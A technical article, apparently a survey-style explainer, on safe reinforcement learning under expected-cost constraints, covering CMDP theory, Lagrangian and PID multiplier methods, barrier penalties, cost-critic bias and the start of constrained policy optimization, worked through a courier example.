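# Safe reinforcement learning under expected cost constraints: online methods, batch methods and the limits of a fixed threshold

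## Maximising reward under a cap on expected cost

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a program) chooses actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In constrained reinforcement learning, actions also carry costs, such as collisions or wear on a motor. The agent must maximise its reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below a threshold set by the designer. The formal model for this problem, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), predates deep learning by decades. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, had computer and communication networks in mind, where an operator wants throughput but has to limit how often the system crashes. Today most of the interest comes from safety. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations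 in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list the cap on expected total cost among the most popular ways to express a safety requirement.

### The model

An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward function r(s, a), a distribution ρ over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each time step t the agent observes the state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives r(s_t, a_t). The environment then moves to a new state with the probabilities that P assigns, which depend on the current state and action alone (the "Markov" part). A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. If it puts all the probability on a single action in every state, the policy is deterministic. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step, and the expected reward return of a policy is

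J_r(π) = E_π( Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ),

where E_π averages over the random start, the random transitions and the policy's own random choices.

A CMDP adds a cost function c(s, a) and a threshold d. The expected cost return J_c(π) is the same discounted sum with c in place of r. In the standard form, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, also use, the problem is to

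maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

Policies that satisfy the inequality are feasible. A problem may have several costs, each with its own threshold, but one is enough for most of what follows. The designer picks the threshold d before training. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019) regard this as a major limitation of the framework.

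If the transition probabilities are known and the state space is small, maximising reward under the cap is a planning problem that a computer can solve exactly. Usually the probabilities are unknown and the agent has to learn from data. In an online method, the agent runs its current policy in the environment, records the rewards and costs, changes the policy and repeats. This lets it test actions whose effects are uncertain, but it incurs real costs while learning, and its early policies may well exceed the cap.

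A batch (or offline) method learns from a fixed dataset produced earlier by another policy, called the behaviour policy. Wachi and colleagues point out that such methods are inherently safe during training, since the agent does not interact with the environment. The difficulty comes at deployment. The dataset has no record of actions the behaviour policy did not take, so the learner has to estimate a new policy's cost from another policy's experience, and the first real test of that estimate is running the new policy. Wachi and colleagues' table of representative methods lists eighteen online entries and five offline ones for the expected-cost problem.

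### A courier with two routes

A courier can deliver a parcel by a fast route or a slow one. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and has a cost of 1, perhaps because it crosses a dangerous junction. The slow route earns 4 and has a cost of 0. There is only one step, so discounting plays no role. If the courier takes the fast route with probability p, the expected reward is J_r = 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p and the expected cost is J_c = p.

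With a threshold of d = 0.25, the cap becomes p ≤ 0.25. Reward rises with p, so the best policy takes the fast route with probability 0.25 and earns 5.5 on average. Without randomising, the courier must either always take the fast route or always take the slow one. Always taking the fast route has a cost of 1, which exceeds the cap, so the courier must always take the slow route and earns 4, which is 1.5 less than the randomised policy earns on average.

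The same thing happens in much larger problems. Beutler and Ross proved it for finite state spaces, using long-run averages of reward and cost instead of discounted sums, and assuming that one particular state is reachable from everywhere. If the threshold is above the lowest attainable cost, there is an optimal policy that is either deterministic or chooses between two deterministic policies at every step with fixed probabilities. In a note added in proof, they showed that the optimal policy needs to randomise in at most one state. For discounted returns, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves more generally that, with M constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy would.

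A policy can hit an average exactly by using memory instead of randomness. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* shows that, for long-run averages and a single constraint, there is also an optimal round-robin policy. For example, a courier who delivers parcels all year can take the fast route on every fourth trip, which gives an average cost of 0.25 and an average reward of 5.5.

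A mixture policy draws one of several policies at the start of an episode and follows it to the end, whereas the policy in the theorem tosses a coin at each step. The two are identical for a courier with one decision but differ in longer problems. A mixture policy's expected reward and cost are exact weighted averages of those of its components. Tossing a coin at each step changes which states the process visits, and Beutler and Ross warn against assuming that the same averages apply.

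If the designer replaces the cap with a fixed penalty λ for each unit of cost, no value of λ singles out the courier's best policy. The fast route is then worth 10 − λ and the slow one 4. The courier always goes fast and breaks the cap when λ is below 6, and always goes slow and earns 4 when λ is above 6. At λ = 6 both routes are worth 4, as is any random mix of them, so p = 0.25 scores no better than p = 0 or p = 1.

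Carrara and colleagues raise the same problem more generally, using the example of a car manufacturer that weighs speed against crashes. For any weights it chooses, the policies that tie for the best weighted sum lie on a line in the plane of expected speed and expected crashes, and the manufacturer cannot control where on that line its car falls. In the courier example, fine-tuning λ does not help, because the courier's behaviour jumps from one extreme to the other as λ passes 6.

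The proof in Beutler and Ross uses this jump to find an optimal policy. The procedure starts at λ = 0 and raises λ, solving the unconstrained problem with reward r − λc at each value. The cost of the solution never increases as λ grows. If the cost equals the threshold at some λ, that solution is optimal. Otherwise the cost jumps past the threshold at a critical λ, where two deterministic policies tie, one with a cost above the threshold and one with a cost below it. Changing the coin's bias moves the expected cost continuously between these two values, so some bias puts it exactly on the threshold. For the courier, the critical λ is 6.

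### The linear programme

For a known finite model there is a more direct route, which Kushwaha and colleagues credit to Eitan Altman's monograph of 1999. Instead of searching over policies, count visits. The occupancy measure x(s, a) of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that the agent is in state s and takes action a:

x(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

Both returns are linear in x, because J_r is the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a) over all state-action pairs and J_c is the sum of x(s, a) c(s, a). The CMDP becomes a linear programme:

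maximise Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d,

Σ_a x(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s,

and x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

The equation for each state s sets visits to s equal to the episodes that start in s plus discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Any x that satisfies these equations corresponds to some policy, given by π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_a′ x(s, a′). Kushwaha and colleagues multiply x by (1 − γ), which makes it a probability distribution. The two sums then equal (1 − γ) times the returns, so the threshold in the programme must be multiplied by the same factor, but their formulas omit this step.

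The courier's programme maximises 10x(fast) + 4x(slow), where the two variables add up to 1 and x(fast) ≤ 0.25. The solution is x(fast) = 0.25 and x(slow) = 0.75.

The linear programme also explains why so little randomising is necessary. If a linear programme has an optimum, it has one at a corner of its feasible region, where the number of positive variables cannot exceed the number of constraints, not counting the sign conditions. Here there is one constraint per state plus one for the cap. Each state the agent visits needs at least one positive variable, so at most one variable is left over, and the policy has to randomise between two actions in at most one state.

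The method needs the full table of transition probabilities and one variable for each state-action pair, so it cannot be used for a robot with camera input. For such problems it is useful only in theory, where it defines the right answer and shows that the answer has a simple form.

### The dual problem and Slater's condition

The penalty λ failed as a way to pick a policy, but it succeeds as a way to find the value of the problem. Define the Lagrangian

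L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

and let g(λ) be its maximum over all policies. For a feasible policy the subtracted term is zero or negative, so L is at least J_r. It follows that g(λ) is an upper bound on what any feasible policy can earn, for every λ. The dual problem is to find the λ with the lowest upper bound, and that λ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier.

For the courier, g(λ) is the larger of 10 − λ and 4, plus 0.25λ. It starts at 10 when λ = 0, falls along the line 10 − 0.75λ until λ = 6, and then rises along 4 + 0.25λ. Its minimum, at λ = 6, is 5.5, which equals the best policy's reward. This value of λ is also the rate at which the best reward rises with the threshold. For a threshold d between 0 and 1, the courier's best reward is 4 + 6d, so it rises by 6 per unit of extra permitted cost. Methods that learn λ from experience raise it when measured cost is above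 the threshold and lower it when cost is below.

A multiplier can also be used to prove that a policy is optimal. Beutler and Ross show that a policy solves the constrained problem if its cost exactly equals the threshold and it maximises the penalised reward for some λ ≥ 0. The mixture with p = 0.25 meets both conditions at λ = 6. "Always slow" also maximises the penalised reward there, but it doesn't meet the first condition because its cost of 0 is below the threshold.

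For a finite CMDP, the two optima are equal whenever some policy is feasible, because a feasible linear programme with a bounded optimum has the same value as its dual. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, extended the approach to countably infinite state spaces, where the two programmes have the same value under suitable conditions.

The result depends on allowing every randomised policy. If the courier can use only deterministic policies, the constrained optimum drops to 4. The dual still gives 5.5, leaving a gap of 1.5, because g(λ) is the same with or without randomisation. The theorem therefore does not automatically cover a restricted family of policies, such as those that a particular neural network can represent.

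Slater's condition is the assumption that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, J_c(π) < d. Its main use is to keep the multiplier within bounds. Let V be the optimal value and take any policy with slack. At the optimal λ, V = g(λ) is at least that policy's reward plus λ times its slack, and rearranging gives

λ ≤ (V − reward of the slack policy) / (slack).

With d = 0.25, the slow route has a slack of 0.25, and the bound is (5.5 − 4) / 0.25 = 6, which equals the multiplier. Someone who does not know V must use the largest conceivable reward gap, 10 − 4 = 6, as the numerator. The bound is then 6/d, which is 24 at d = 0.25 and 600 at d = 0.01.

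At d = 0 the condition fails. No route has negative cost, so "always slow" meets the cap exactly and no policy has a cost below it. The dual still gives the right value, 4, but every λ from 6 upwards attains it, so there is no longer a largest optimal multiplier. A rule that raises λ when cost is above the threshold and lowers it when cost is below can now never lower λ, because cost is never below zero.

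With infinitely many actions, there may be no finite penalty λ that produces a feasible policy. Suppose the courier chooses any speed a between 0 and 1, earns √a and incurs cost a, again with d = 0. Only a = 0 is feasible, but for λ ≥ 1/2 the courier's best speed is 1/(4λ²), which is positive however large λ is. Beutler and Ross note that such cases exist when the threshold equals the smallest attainable cost, and that their Lagrangian method cannot handle them.

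### What an average leaves uncontrolled

With d = 0.25, the optimal courier satisfies the constraint even though one run in four has cost 1, because J_c ≤ d limits only the expected cost, not the cost of a single run. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) object in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that runs can exceed the threshold frequently even when the expected cost satisfies it, because the average doesn't show the long tail of high-cost runs. They fit a statistical model to that tail and constrain a high quantile of the cost instead of the mean.

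How bad this is depends on what the cost measures. When costs are never negative, Markov's inequality limits the share of runs that can reach k times the expected cost to at most 1/k. The courier reaches this bound, with a quarter of runs at four times the cap. If an episode's cost is 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of an accident, which is often exactly what a designer wants to limit. The objection is strongest when costs vary in size, because a cost of 0.25 in every run and a cost of 100 in one run out of 400 have the same expected cost, so the constraint treats them the same.

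Averaging also lets a policy exceed the cap in one situation if it stays far enough below it in another. Suppose the courier goes to one of two districts with equal probability, and the fast route earns 10 in the first and 20 in the second, with everything else as before and d = 0.5. The best policy goes slow in the first district and fast in the second, and its expected cost from the start is 0.5. Once the courier is in the second district, however, the expected cost is 1, twice the cap, while in the first it is below the cap. Bellman's principle of optimality, that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from any state the plan reaches, no longer holds. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that constraints on expected frequencies can have this effect even when the optimal policy is unique, but that constraints on each sample path do not.

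The main alternatives constrain the distribution of the total discounted cost C of a run. A chance constraint requires that C exceed d with probability at most ε. Equivalently, the value at risk, which is the smallest level that C exceeds with probability at most ε, must be at most d. A chance constraint doesn't limit how far a run can exceed d, and it isn't always stricter than a cap on expected cost. For example, with ε = 0.5 the courier could go fast half the time. Conditional value at risk accounts for the size of the overruns because it is the average cost over the worst ε share of runs. Capping it at d implies both the chance constraint and the cap on expected cost.

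These constraints can depend on more than the occupancy measure x(s, a), so they lack the structure that made the CMDP easy. Suppose a courier makes two trips, with no discounting. Under one plan, the courier tosses a coin to decide which trip will be fast, so the total cost is always 1. Under another, the coin decides whether both trips or neither will be fast, so the total is 2 or 0. The plans have the same occupancy measure and expected cost but different tails, so no function of x(s, a) can distinguish them. Lu and Yi (2026) also note in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that the set of feasible policies under a chance constraint is generally nonconvex.

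Lu and Yi get around the problem by letting the policy keep account of how much cost the run may still incur. Working backwards from a finite horizon, their method computes, for each state, time and remaining allowance, a pessimistic bound on the probability that the allowance will run out. The bound uses the worst transition probabilities that are compatible with the data. Because the uncertainty attaches to individual transitions, the same samples certify every candidate policy at once. With high probability the policy that the method returns satisfies the original chance constraint and earns nearly as much as the best policy with a safety margin. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples grows as

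|S||A| × ( 1/((1 − γ)³η²) + 1/((1 − γ)m²) ),

where η is the tolerated loss of reward and m is the margin, and Lu and Yi prove that no learner can do substantially better in the worst case. The assumptions are heavy, though. The learner can sample any state-action pair at will, each pair leads to only a few possible next states, and a planner exists that solves the remaining optimisation problem. Lu and Yi do not claim that such a planner would run in reasonable time.

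Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, aim at larger problems with continuous actions. Their method, Canary, relies on Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large overrun from the mean and variance of the cost alone. Mean and variance are easier to estimate than the frequency of rare events, so the constraint stays stable when ε is small. The price is caution, because the bound has to hold for every distribution with that mean and variance. The courier shows how much reward each requirement leaves when d = 0.25 and ε = 0.1:

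| Requirement | Highest probability of the fast route | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.25 | 0.25 | 5.50 |
| Cost above 0.25 in at most 10% of runs | 0.10 | 4.60 |
| Average cost of the worst 10% of runs at most 0.25 | 0.025 | 4.15 |
| Cantelli bound on the 10% chance constraint | about 0.007 | 4.04 |
| Cost at most 0.25 in every run | 0 | 4.00 |

In Tangri and Calliess's experiments on three benchmark environments, Canary was the only method tested that reliably met the chance constraint during training. Their theory bounds how far a single update can overshoot, assuming bounded costs and ignoring estimation error, but they state that no update is guaranteed to meet the constraint.

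## Online methods that learn a Lagrange multiplier

Beutler and Ross found the critical multiplier by solving the penalised problem exactly for one λ after another. An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't solve the problem exactly, but it can search for the multiplier approximately. It acts, measures how far its average cost is from the threshold, and adjusts λ slightly up or down while the policy is still improving. Algorithms of this kind are called primal-dual methods, where "primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to the multiplier.

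### The loop and what it does to the courier

One round of the basic algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Average over the episodes to estimate J_r and J_c.
3. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using r − λc as the reward.
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + α(J_c − d)), where α > 0 is a step size.

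Step 4 is gradient descent on the Lagrangian with respect to λ, where the derivative is d − J_c. Taking the maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the policy for incurring cost.

Suppose that in the courier example d = 0.25, α = 1 and λ starts at 0. The courier always takes the best route for the current λ (the slow one if the routes tie), and step 4 uses that route's exact expected cost. Each fast round then raises λ by 0.75, and each slow round lowers it by 0.25.

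| Round | λ during the round | Route | Expected cost | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fast | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 to 7 | 0.75 to 4.5 | fast | 1 | up by 0.75 each time |
| 8 | 5.25 | fast | 1 | 6 |
| 9 | 6 | slow (tie) | 0 | 5.75 |
| 10 | 5.75 | fast | 1 | 6.5 |
| 11 | 6.5 | slow | 0 | 6.25 |
| 12 | 6.25 | slow | 0 | 6 |
| 13 | 6 | slow (tie) | 0 | 5.75 |

It takes eight updates for λ to reach 6, and every policy until then has four times the permitted cost. From round 10 onwards, a pattern of one fast round and three slow ones repeats forever. Over any four consecutive rounds of this pattern, the average cost is 0.25 and the average reward is 5.5. These are the optimal values, but no single policy in the run is optimal. To achieve these averages in deployment, the designer has to keep the policies from a whole cycle and deploy them as a mixture policy. This is awkward with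 large neural networks, and averaging the networks' weights is no substitute because the averaged network may not behave like the mixture. In deep learning, designers usually deploy the last policy instead.

The initial violations follow from the update rule. As long as λ does not hit zero, summing step 4 over K rounds shows that the total excess cost, the sum of J_c − d, equals the change in λ divided by α. With α = 1, raising λ from 0 to 6 therefore requires a total excess of 6, which the courier accumulates over eight rounds at 0.75 per round. With α = 8, λ would reach 6 in one round but would then swing between 4 and 10.

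### What the convergence proofs assume

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) gave an early version for reinforcement learning in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. Their cost was the probability of entering an error state. Their algorithm, which they presented as a heuristic, adapted the weight between reward and risk until it found a policy whose risk was below the threshold. Abe and colleagues (2010) used the constrained model in a system for tax collection in New York State.

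A convergence proof must account for the policy and the multiplier each changing in response to the other. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) uses the standard method of updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy. Let η_k be the policy's step size in round k and α_k the multiplier's. Both must shrink slowly enough that their sums are infinite, so that the updates can move any distance from the starting point, and fast enough that the sums of their squares are finite, so that the effect of sampling noise dies out. The ratio α_k/η_k must also go to zero. The choice η_k = k^(−0.6) and α_k = 1/k meets all three conditions.

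The multiplier λ eventually changes so slowly compared with the policy that it is practically constant while the policy converges to a local optimum for that λ. The updates to λ can therefore be analysed separately, as if the policy were always at such an optimum. Using the Lagrangian to measure progress, one can then show that the policy and λ converge to a local saddle point, where no small change to the policy improves the penalised reward and no change to λ lowers it.

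Chow and colleagues prove that, under a cap on conditional value at risk, their algorithm converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy. The algorithm also estimates the value at risk, and it updates that estimate faster than the policy and the multiplier. A cap on expected cost doesn't need the estimate, so two update speeds are enough. The theorem assumes that episodes have a bounded length, that the action probabilities vary smoothly with the policy's parameters, and that some policy strictly satisfies the constraint (Slater's condition). It doesn't give a convergence rate or limit constraint violations during training.

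In its general form, the two-speed argument needs the settled policy to change continuously with λ, but the courier's best route jumps from fast to slow at λ = 6, exactly where λ has to settle. An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness and is common in deep reinforcement learning, removes the jump. If the courier's objective includes T times the entropy of its choice, the best probability of taking the fast route is 1/(1 + e^((λ−6)/T)), which falls smoothly as λ rises. This probability equals the required 0.25 at λ = 6 + T ln 3, so the loop can settle there with the right policy, although the multiplier is a little above 6.

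Updating after whole episodes is also slow, because the total reward of a long episode is noisy. Actor-critic methods use a second network, the critic, which learns to predict future reward from each state and can be updated after every step. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduced RCPO, in which a single critic learns the value of the penalised reward r − λc. The critic should learn fastest, then the policy, then λ.

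RCPO also handles constraints that are not discounted sums, such as a cap on a robot's average torque over an episode. A critic cannot learn these by the usual recursion, so RCPO trains the policy on the discounted cost instead and updates λ using the true constraint, measured over whole episodes. The convergence theorem guarantees that RCPO ends at a policy that satisfies the constraint, provided that every local minimum of the discounted cost satisfies it. For a torque limit, the policy that applies no torque is a local minimum that satisfies the constraint. The assumption fails if the policy can get stuck where no small change reduces the discounted cost but the constraint is still violated. λ can then grow without ever producing a feasible policy.

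The theorem guarantees a feasible policy but not necessarily an optimal one, and the experiments of Tessler and colleagues show the difference. They trained six simulated robots to move with average torque below 25%. A fixed penalty of λ = 0.1 met the limit on four robots and missed it on the other two, so this coefficient did not work for every robot. RCPO met the limit on three and slightly exceeded it on the other three, reaching 26.7% in the worst case. On one of these, Walker2d, a policy trained with no penalty used 24.6% torque and earned a reward of 3,364, while RCPO used 25.2% and earned 592. The critic's learning rate in the experiments was also half the policy's, although the proof requires the critic to learn faster than the policy.

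PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) used as a baseline in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, puts the same multiplier on top of proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO takes several small improvement steps on each batch of episodes. For each recorded action, let q be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be its advantage, meaning how much better it is than the old policy's average in that state. PPO maximises the average of

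min( qA, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where the clip function cuts q off at the ends of a narrow interval around 1. This removes any incentive to push the probability further in one batch. The cost term has the same form with a maximum instead of a minimum, so the estimate is pessimistic about both reward and cost.

The theorems above don't cover PPO-Lagrangian as people normally run it, with clipped updates and a multiplier step size that doesn't shrink. It became a standard baseline because it works in practice. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) report in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that, in the comparison by Ray and colleagues, simple Lagrangian algorithms matched or outperformed constrained policy optimization (CPO), a more elaborate method that restricts each update.

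### Oscillation and delay

The proofs require the multiplier to change slowly, so violations accumulate before the penalty takes full effect. Stooke and colleagues explain the resulting oscillation in terms of control engineering. Step 4 sums past errors, so λ reflects the whole history of J_c − d. Engineers call this integral control, which is well known to be prone to overshoot. λ is at its peak when the cost comes down to the threshold, and it keeps pushing the cost down until enough rounds below the threshold have reduced λ.

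A courier that adjusts gradually shows the mechanism. Suppose the probability p of the fast route moves at speed η(6 − λ), which is the slope of the penalised reward times a learning rate, while λ moves at speed α(p − 0.25). As long as p stays between 0 and 1 and λ above 0, combining the two gives

p″ = −ηα (p − 0.25),

the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. The probability swings around 0.25 forever, with a period of 2π/√(ηα). In general there is some friction, which depends on the curvature of the reward and cost as functions of the policy's parameters. The courier has none because both of its returns are straight lines in p.

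The remedy of Stooke and colleagues is a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. In each round it computes

λ = max( 0, K_P (J_c − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_c − J_c,prev) ),

where I is the running sum of J_c − d, kept at or above zero, and J_c,prev is the cost in the previous round. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives back the ordinary update.

The proportional term responds immediately to the current violation. In the gradual courier, it adds −ηK_P p′ to the right-hand side of the equation, which damps the swings like friction. It is not enough by itself, because it is zero when the cost is on target, and the courier still needs λ = 6 at that point. With K_P = 10 and no other terms, the courier would settle at p = 0.85, where the excess of 0.6 produces a multiplier of 6. The integral term removes this permanent error. The derivative term raises λ while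 the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the threshold, and has no effect when the cost is falling. It can prevent an overshoot, but it also reacts to noise, so Stooke and colleagues had to smooth its input.

"Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods" tests the controller on top of PPO in Safety Gym, where simulated robots move towards goals past hazards. With integral control alone, the cost oscillated or overshot in most environments. Raising the integral gain K_I shrank the swings and eventually removed them, but at K_I = 0.1 the reward fell too, because the noisy multiplier jumped between extremes and left the policy little time to learn the task. Adding the proportional term damped the swings at moderate K_I and kept the reward high. In all four environments where K_I was varied systematically, the proportional term reduced the total violation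 during training for every K_I below about 0.1.

This evidence is empirical. The analysis explains where the damping comes from but does not bound violations, and Stooke and colleagues tuned the coefficients by hand. No rule for λ, including PID control, can make a courier that jumps straight to the best route settle at p = 0.25, because no value of λ makes p = 0.25 the only best choice.

Delay also depends on the units of reward. If the courier earns 100 and 40 instead of 10 and 4, the critical multiplier is 60, and with α = 1, λ takes 80 updates to reach it instead of eight. Scaling the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but the multiplier it needs grows in proportion, so λ takes longer to reach it. Tessler and colleagues describe RCPO as invariant to the scale of the reward, which is true of the best policy but not of this delay. Stooke and colleagues correct for reward scale by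 multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's, so that the two gradients always have equal influence at λ = 1. With this correction, learning curves on one navigation task were nearly identical when the reward was scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

A large multiplier also inflates the penalised reward, and with it the size of the policy updates. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ fixes this without changing which policy is best. At λ = 6, reward then has a weight of 1/7 and cost a weight of 6/7.

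### Penalties that react to the distance from the threshold

PID control sizes its correction by the amount of excess cost, but how hard that excess is to remove depends on how strongly the cost responds to the policy's parameters. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) takes this into account. If g = J_c − d is the excess and ∇g is its gradient with respect to the parameters, then to a first approximation the shortest parameter change that brings g to zero has length g/‖∇g‖. For a given excess, the steeper the cost, the smaller the step needed, and a larger step would overshoot.

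Their method, constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO), therefore replaces λ in the policy update with

λ + κ max(0, g) / ‖∇g‖²,

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess that the correction aims to remove. The multiplier itself follows the ordinary update. The extra term vanishes whenever the constraint holds, so the first-order conditions for an optimum have the same solutions as before. With κ = 0, CSPO is PPO-Lagrangian.

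If p is the courier's only parameter, ∇g is 1 and the extra term amounts to subtracting (κ/2)(p − 0.25)² from the objective when p exceeds 0.25. If κ = 1, α = 0.5 and the courier chooses the best p for the new objective in every round, it goes fast every time until λ reaches 5.25. After that the best choice is p = 0.25 + (6 − λ), so p goes from 1 to 0.625 to 0.44 and approaches 0.25 as λ approaches 6. With the squared penalty, the best p falls gradually instead of jumping, so the policy itself converges, whereas previously only the average was right. The early violations remain because λ needs 14 updates to reach 5.25, compared with 16 to reach 6 under the ordinary rule with the same α.

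Belouadah and colleagues prove that a CSPO step reduces the cost once the excess is large enough, but the required excess grows with the reward gradient. For the courier it is 6/κ, and the excess can never be more than 0.75, so the guarantee never applies. In their experiments, CSPO's final cost stayed within the cap on all nine simulated tasks, although on HalfCheetah several older methods earned more reward without exceeding the cap. They used κ = 0.85 for running robots and 0.3 for navigation, so κ is one more number to tune. The correction also depends on a good estimate of the cost gradient, which is hard to get when costs are rare.

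*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the policy before it breaks the cap, whereas CSPO's extra term takes effect only afterwards. Instead of learning a separate multiplier, the method subtracts the barrier −(1/τ) log(−g) from the objective. This barrier rises ever more steeply as the cost approaches the cap from below. Its slope, 1/(τ|g|), acts as the multiplier and responds immediately to the current cost. From g = −1/τ² onward, a straight line with slope τ replaces the logarithm, so that the penalty stays finite when the policy breaks the constraint.

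The courier's best response is p = 0.25 − 1/(6τ), which earns 5.5 − 1/τ. With τ = 20, p ≈ 0.242 and the reward is 5.45. The loss of 1/τ equals the duality gap that Yang and colleagues allow for one constraint. They allow a further term for an exploration bonus that they add near the boundary. The barrier's slope can never exceed τ, so if τ is below 6, the barrier is too weak to outweigh the courier's reward and the courier always goes fast. The designer therefore has to pick a τ above the optimal multiplier without knowing that multiplier's value.

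A Lagrangian method can impose a penalty even while the constraint holds. In rounds 11 and 12 of the courier's run, for example, the cost is zero and λ is still above 6. Yang and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they motivate the barrier by arguing that there is no penalty in this case. However, the ordinary multiplier does not increase as the cost approaches the cap from below.

They also claim that their method's cumulative violation is smaller than that of Lagrangian methods by a margin that grows without limit. As stated, this cannot hold for every problem, because with a cap of d = 1 no courier can violate the constraint under any method. The experiments are better evidence. On four running tasks, the barrier method's average final cost was always below the cap and varied far less between runs than TRPO-Lagrangian's. TRPO-Lagrangian adds a learned multiplier to TRPO, a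 predecessor of PPO.

### Cost critics that underestimate

All these corrections assume that the policy update uses accurate estimates of which actions are costly. In deep reinforcement learning, these estimates come from a cost critic. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared critics' predictions with the average discounted cost over 1,000 real episodes, for both CPO and PID Lagrangian control. In the environments examined, the critics consistently underestimated the cost during training.

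The critic underestimates the cost of the chosen actions because the policy selects actions with low estimates. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 1, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two is 0.5 three times out of four. If the policy picks the action with the lower estimate, the estimate for the chosen action therefore averages 0.75. The critic then uses such estimates as targets for earlier states, which spreads the error backwards. The same effect occurs in ordinary reinforcement learning, where maximising over noisy values makes rewards look too high.

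The harm this does depends on which cost step 4 uses to update λ. RCPO and the PID method use costs measured over whole episodes, so λ keeps rising while the true cost exceeds the cap, although the policy update may push in a poor direction. If step 4 instead uses the critic's prediction, training can converge to a policy that breaks the cap.

Gao, Ding and colleagues counter the bias by giving the agent a memory of unsafe states it has recently visited. When the current state resembles its nearest neighbours in that memory, they add an "intrinsic" cost to the critic's training target. This raises the estimate mainly in regions where the agent has already incurred high costs. The weight on the added cost rises when the critic has been underestimating and falls when it has been overestimating, and it also shrinks over time so that the critic can converge. The correction ideally requires the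 true optimal cost, which is unknown, so the implementation substitutes the discounted cost observed in the current policy's episodes.

In language-model training, even the cost of a single step may be an estimate. *Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) collected separate human judgements of how helpful and how harmful a model's responses were. It trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements, then ran PPO with a multiplier λ that rose whenever the average cost score was above the threshold. The developer therefore doesn't have to choose the relative weight of helpfulness and harm in advance. But the constraint applies to the cost model's scores, so λ cannot respond to harm that those scores miss. And because the threshold applies to an average over prompts, very low scores on innocuous requests can offset high scores on dangerous ones.

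## Online methods that restrict each policy update

Under the ordinary multiplier update, the courier took the fast route for eight rounds before λ was high enough to stop it. An agent can avoid this by checking that a new policy's expected cost will stay within the threshold before adopting it. But all the agent's data come from the current policy, so it has to predict the cost of a policy it has never run. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, CPO, which keeps each new policy close to the current one, where such predictions are most accurate.

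### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

Let π be the current policy and π′ a candidate. The cost advantage A_c(s, a) is the extra expected cost of taking action a in state s and then following π, compared with following π all along. Write E_{s∼π, a∼π′} for an average in which the states come from the discounted visits of π and the actions from π′. An identity from earlier work by Kakade and Langford gives the exact difference in cost:

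J_c(π′) − J_c(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E_{s∼π′, a∼π′} A_c(s, a).

The right-hand side needs the states that π′ would visit, and the agent has no data on those. CPO uses the states that π visited instead, which gives the surrogate cost

J_c(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E_{s∼π, a∼π′} A_c(s, a).

The agent can estimate this from its own records by weighting each recorded action by π′(a | s)/π(a | s).

For the one-decision courier the surrogate is exact, because the policy doesn't affect which state the courier faces. In longer problems it misses some interactions between changes to the policy in different states. Suppose a courier enters a dangerous district with probability 0.1 and speeds there with probability 0.1, and speeding costs 1. Ignoring discounting, the expected cost is 0.01. If a new policy raises both probabilities to 0.2, the true cost is 0.04, but the surrogate predicts 0.03, because it weights the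 extra speeding by how often the old policy entered the district. If both probabilities rise to 1, the surrogate predicts 0.19 and the true cost is 1.

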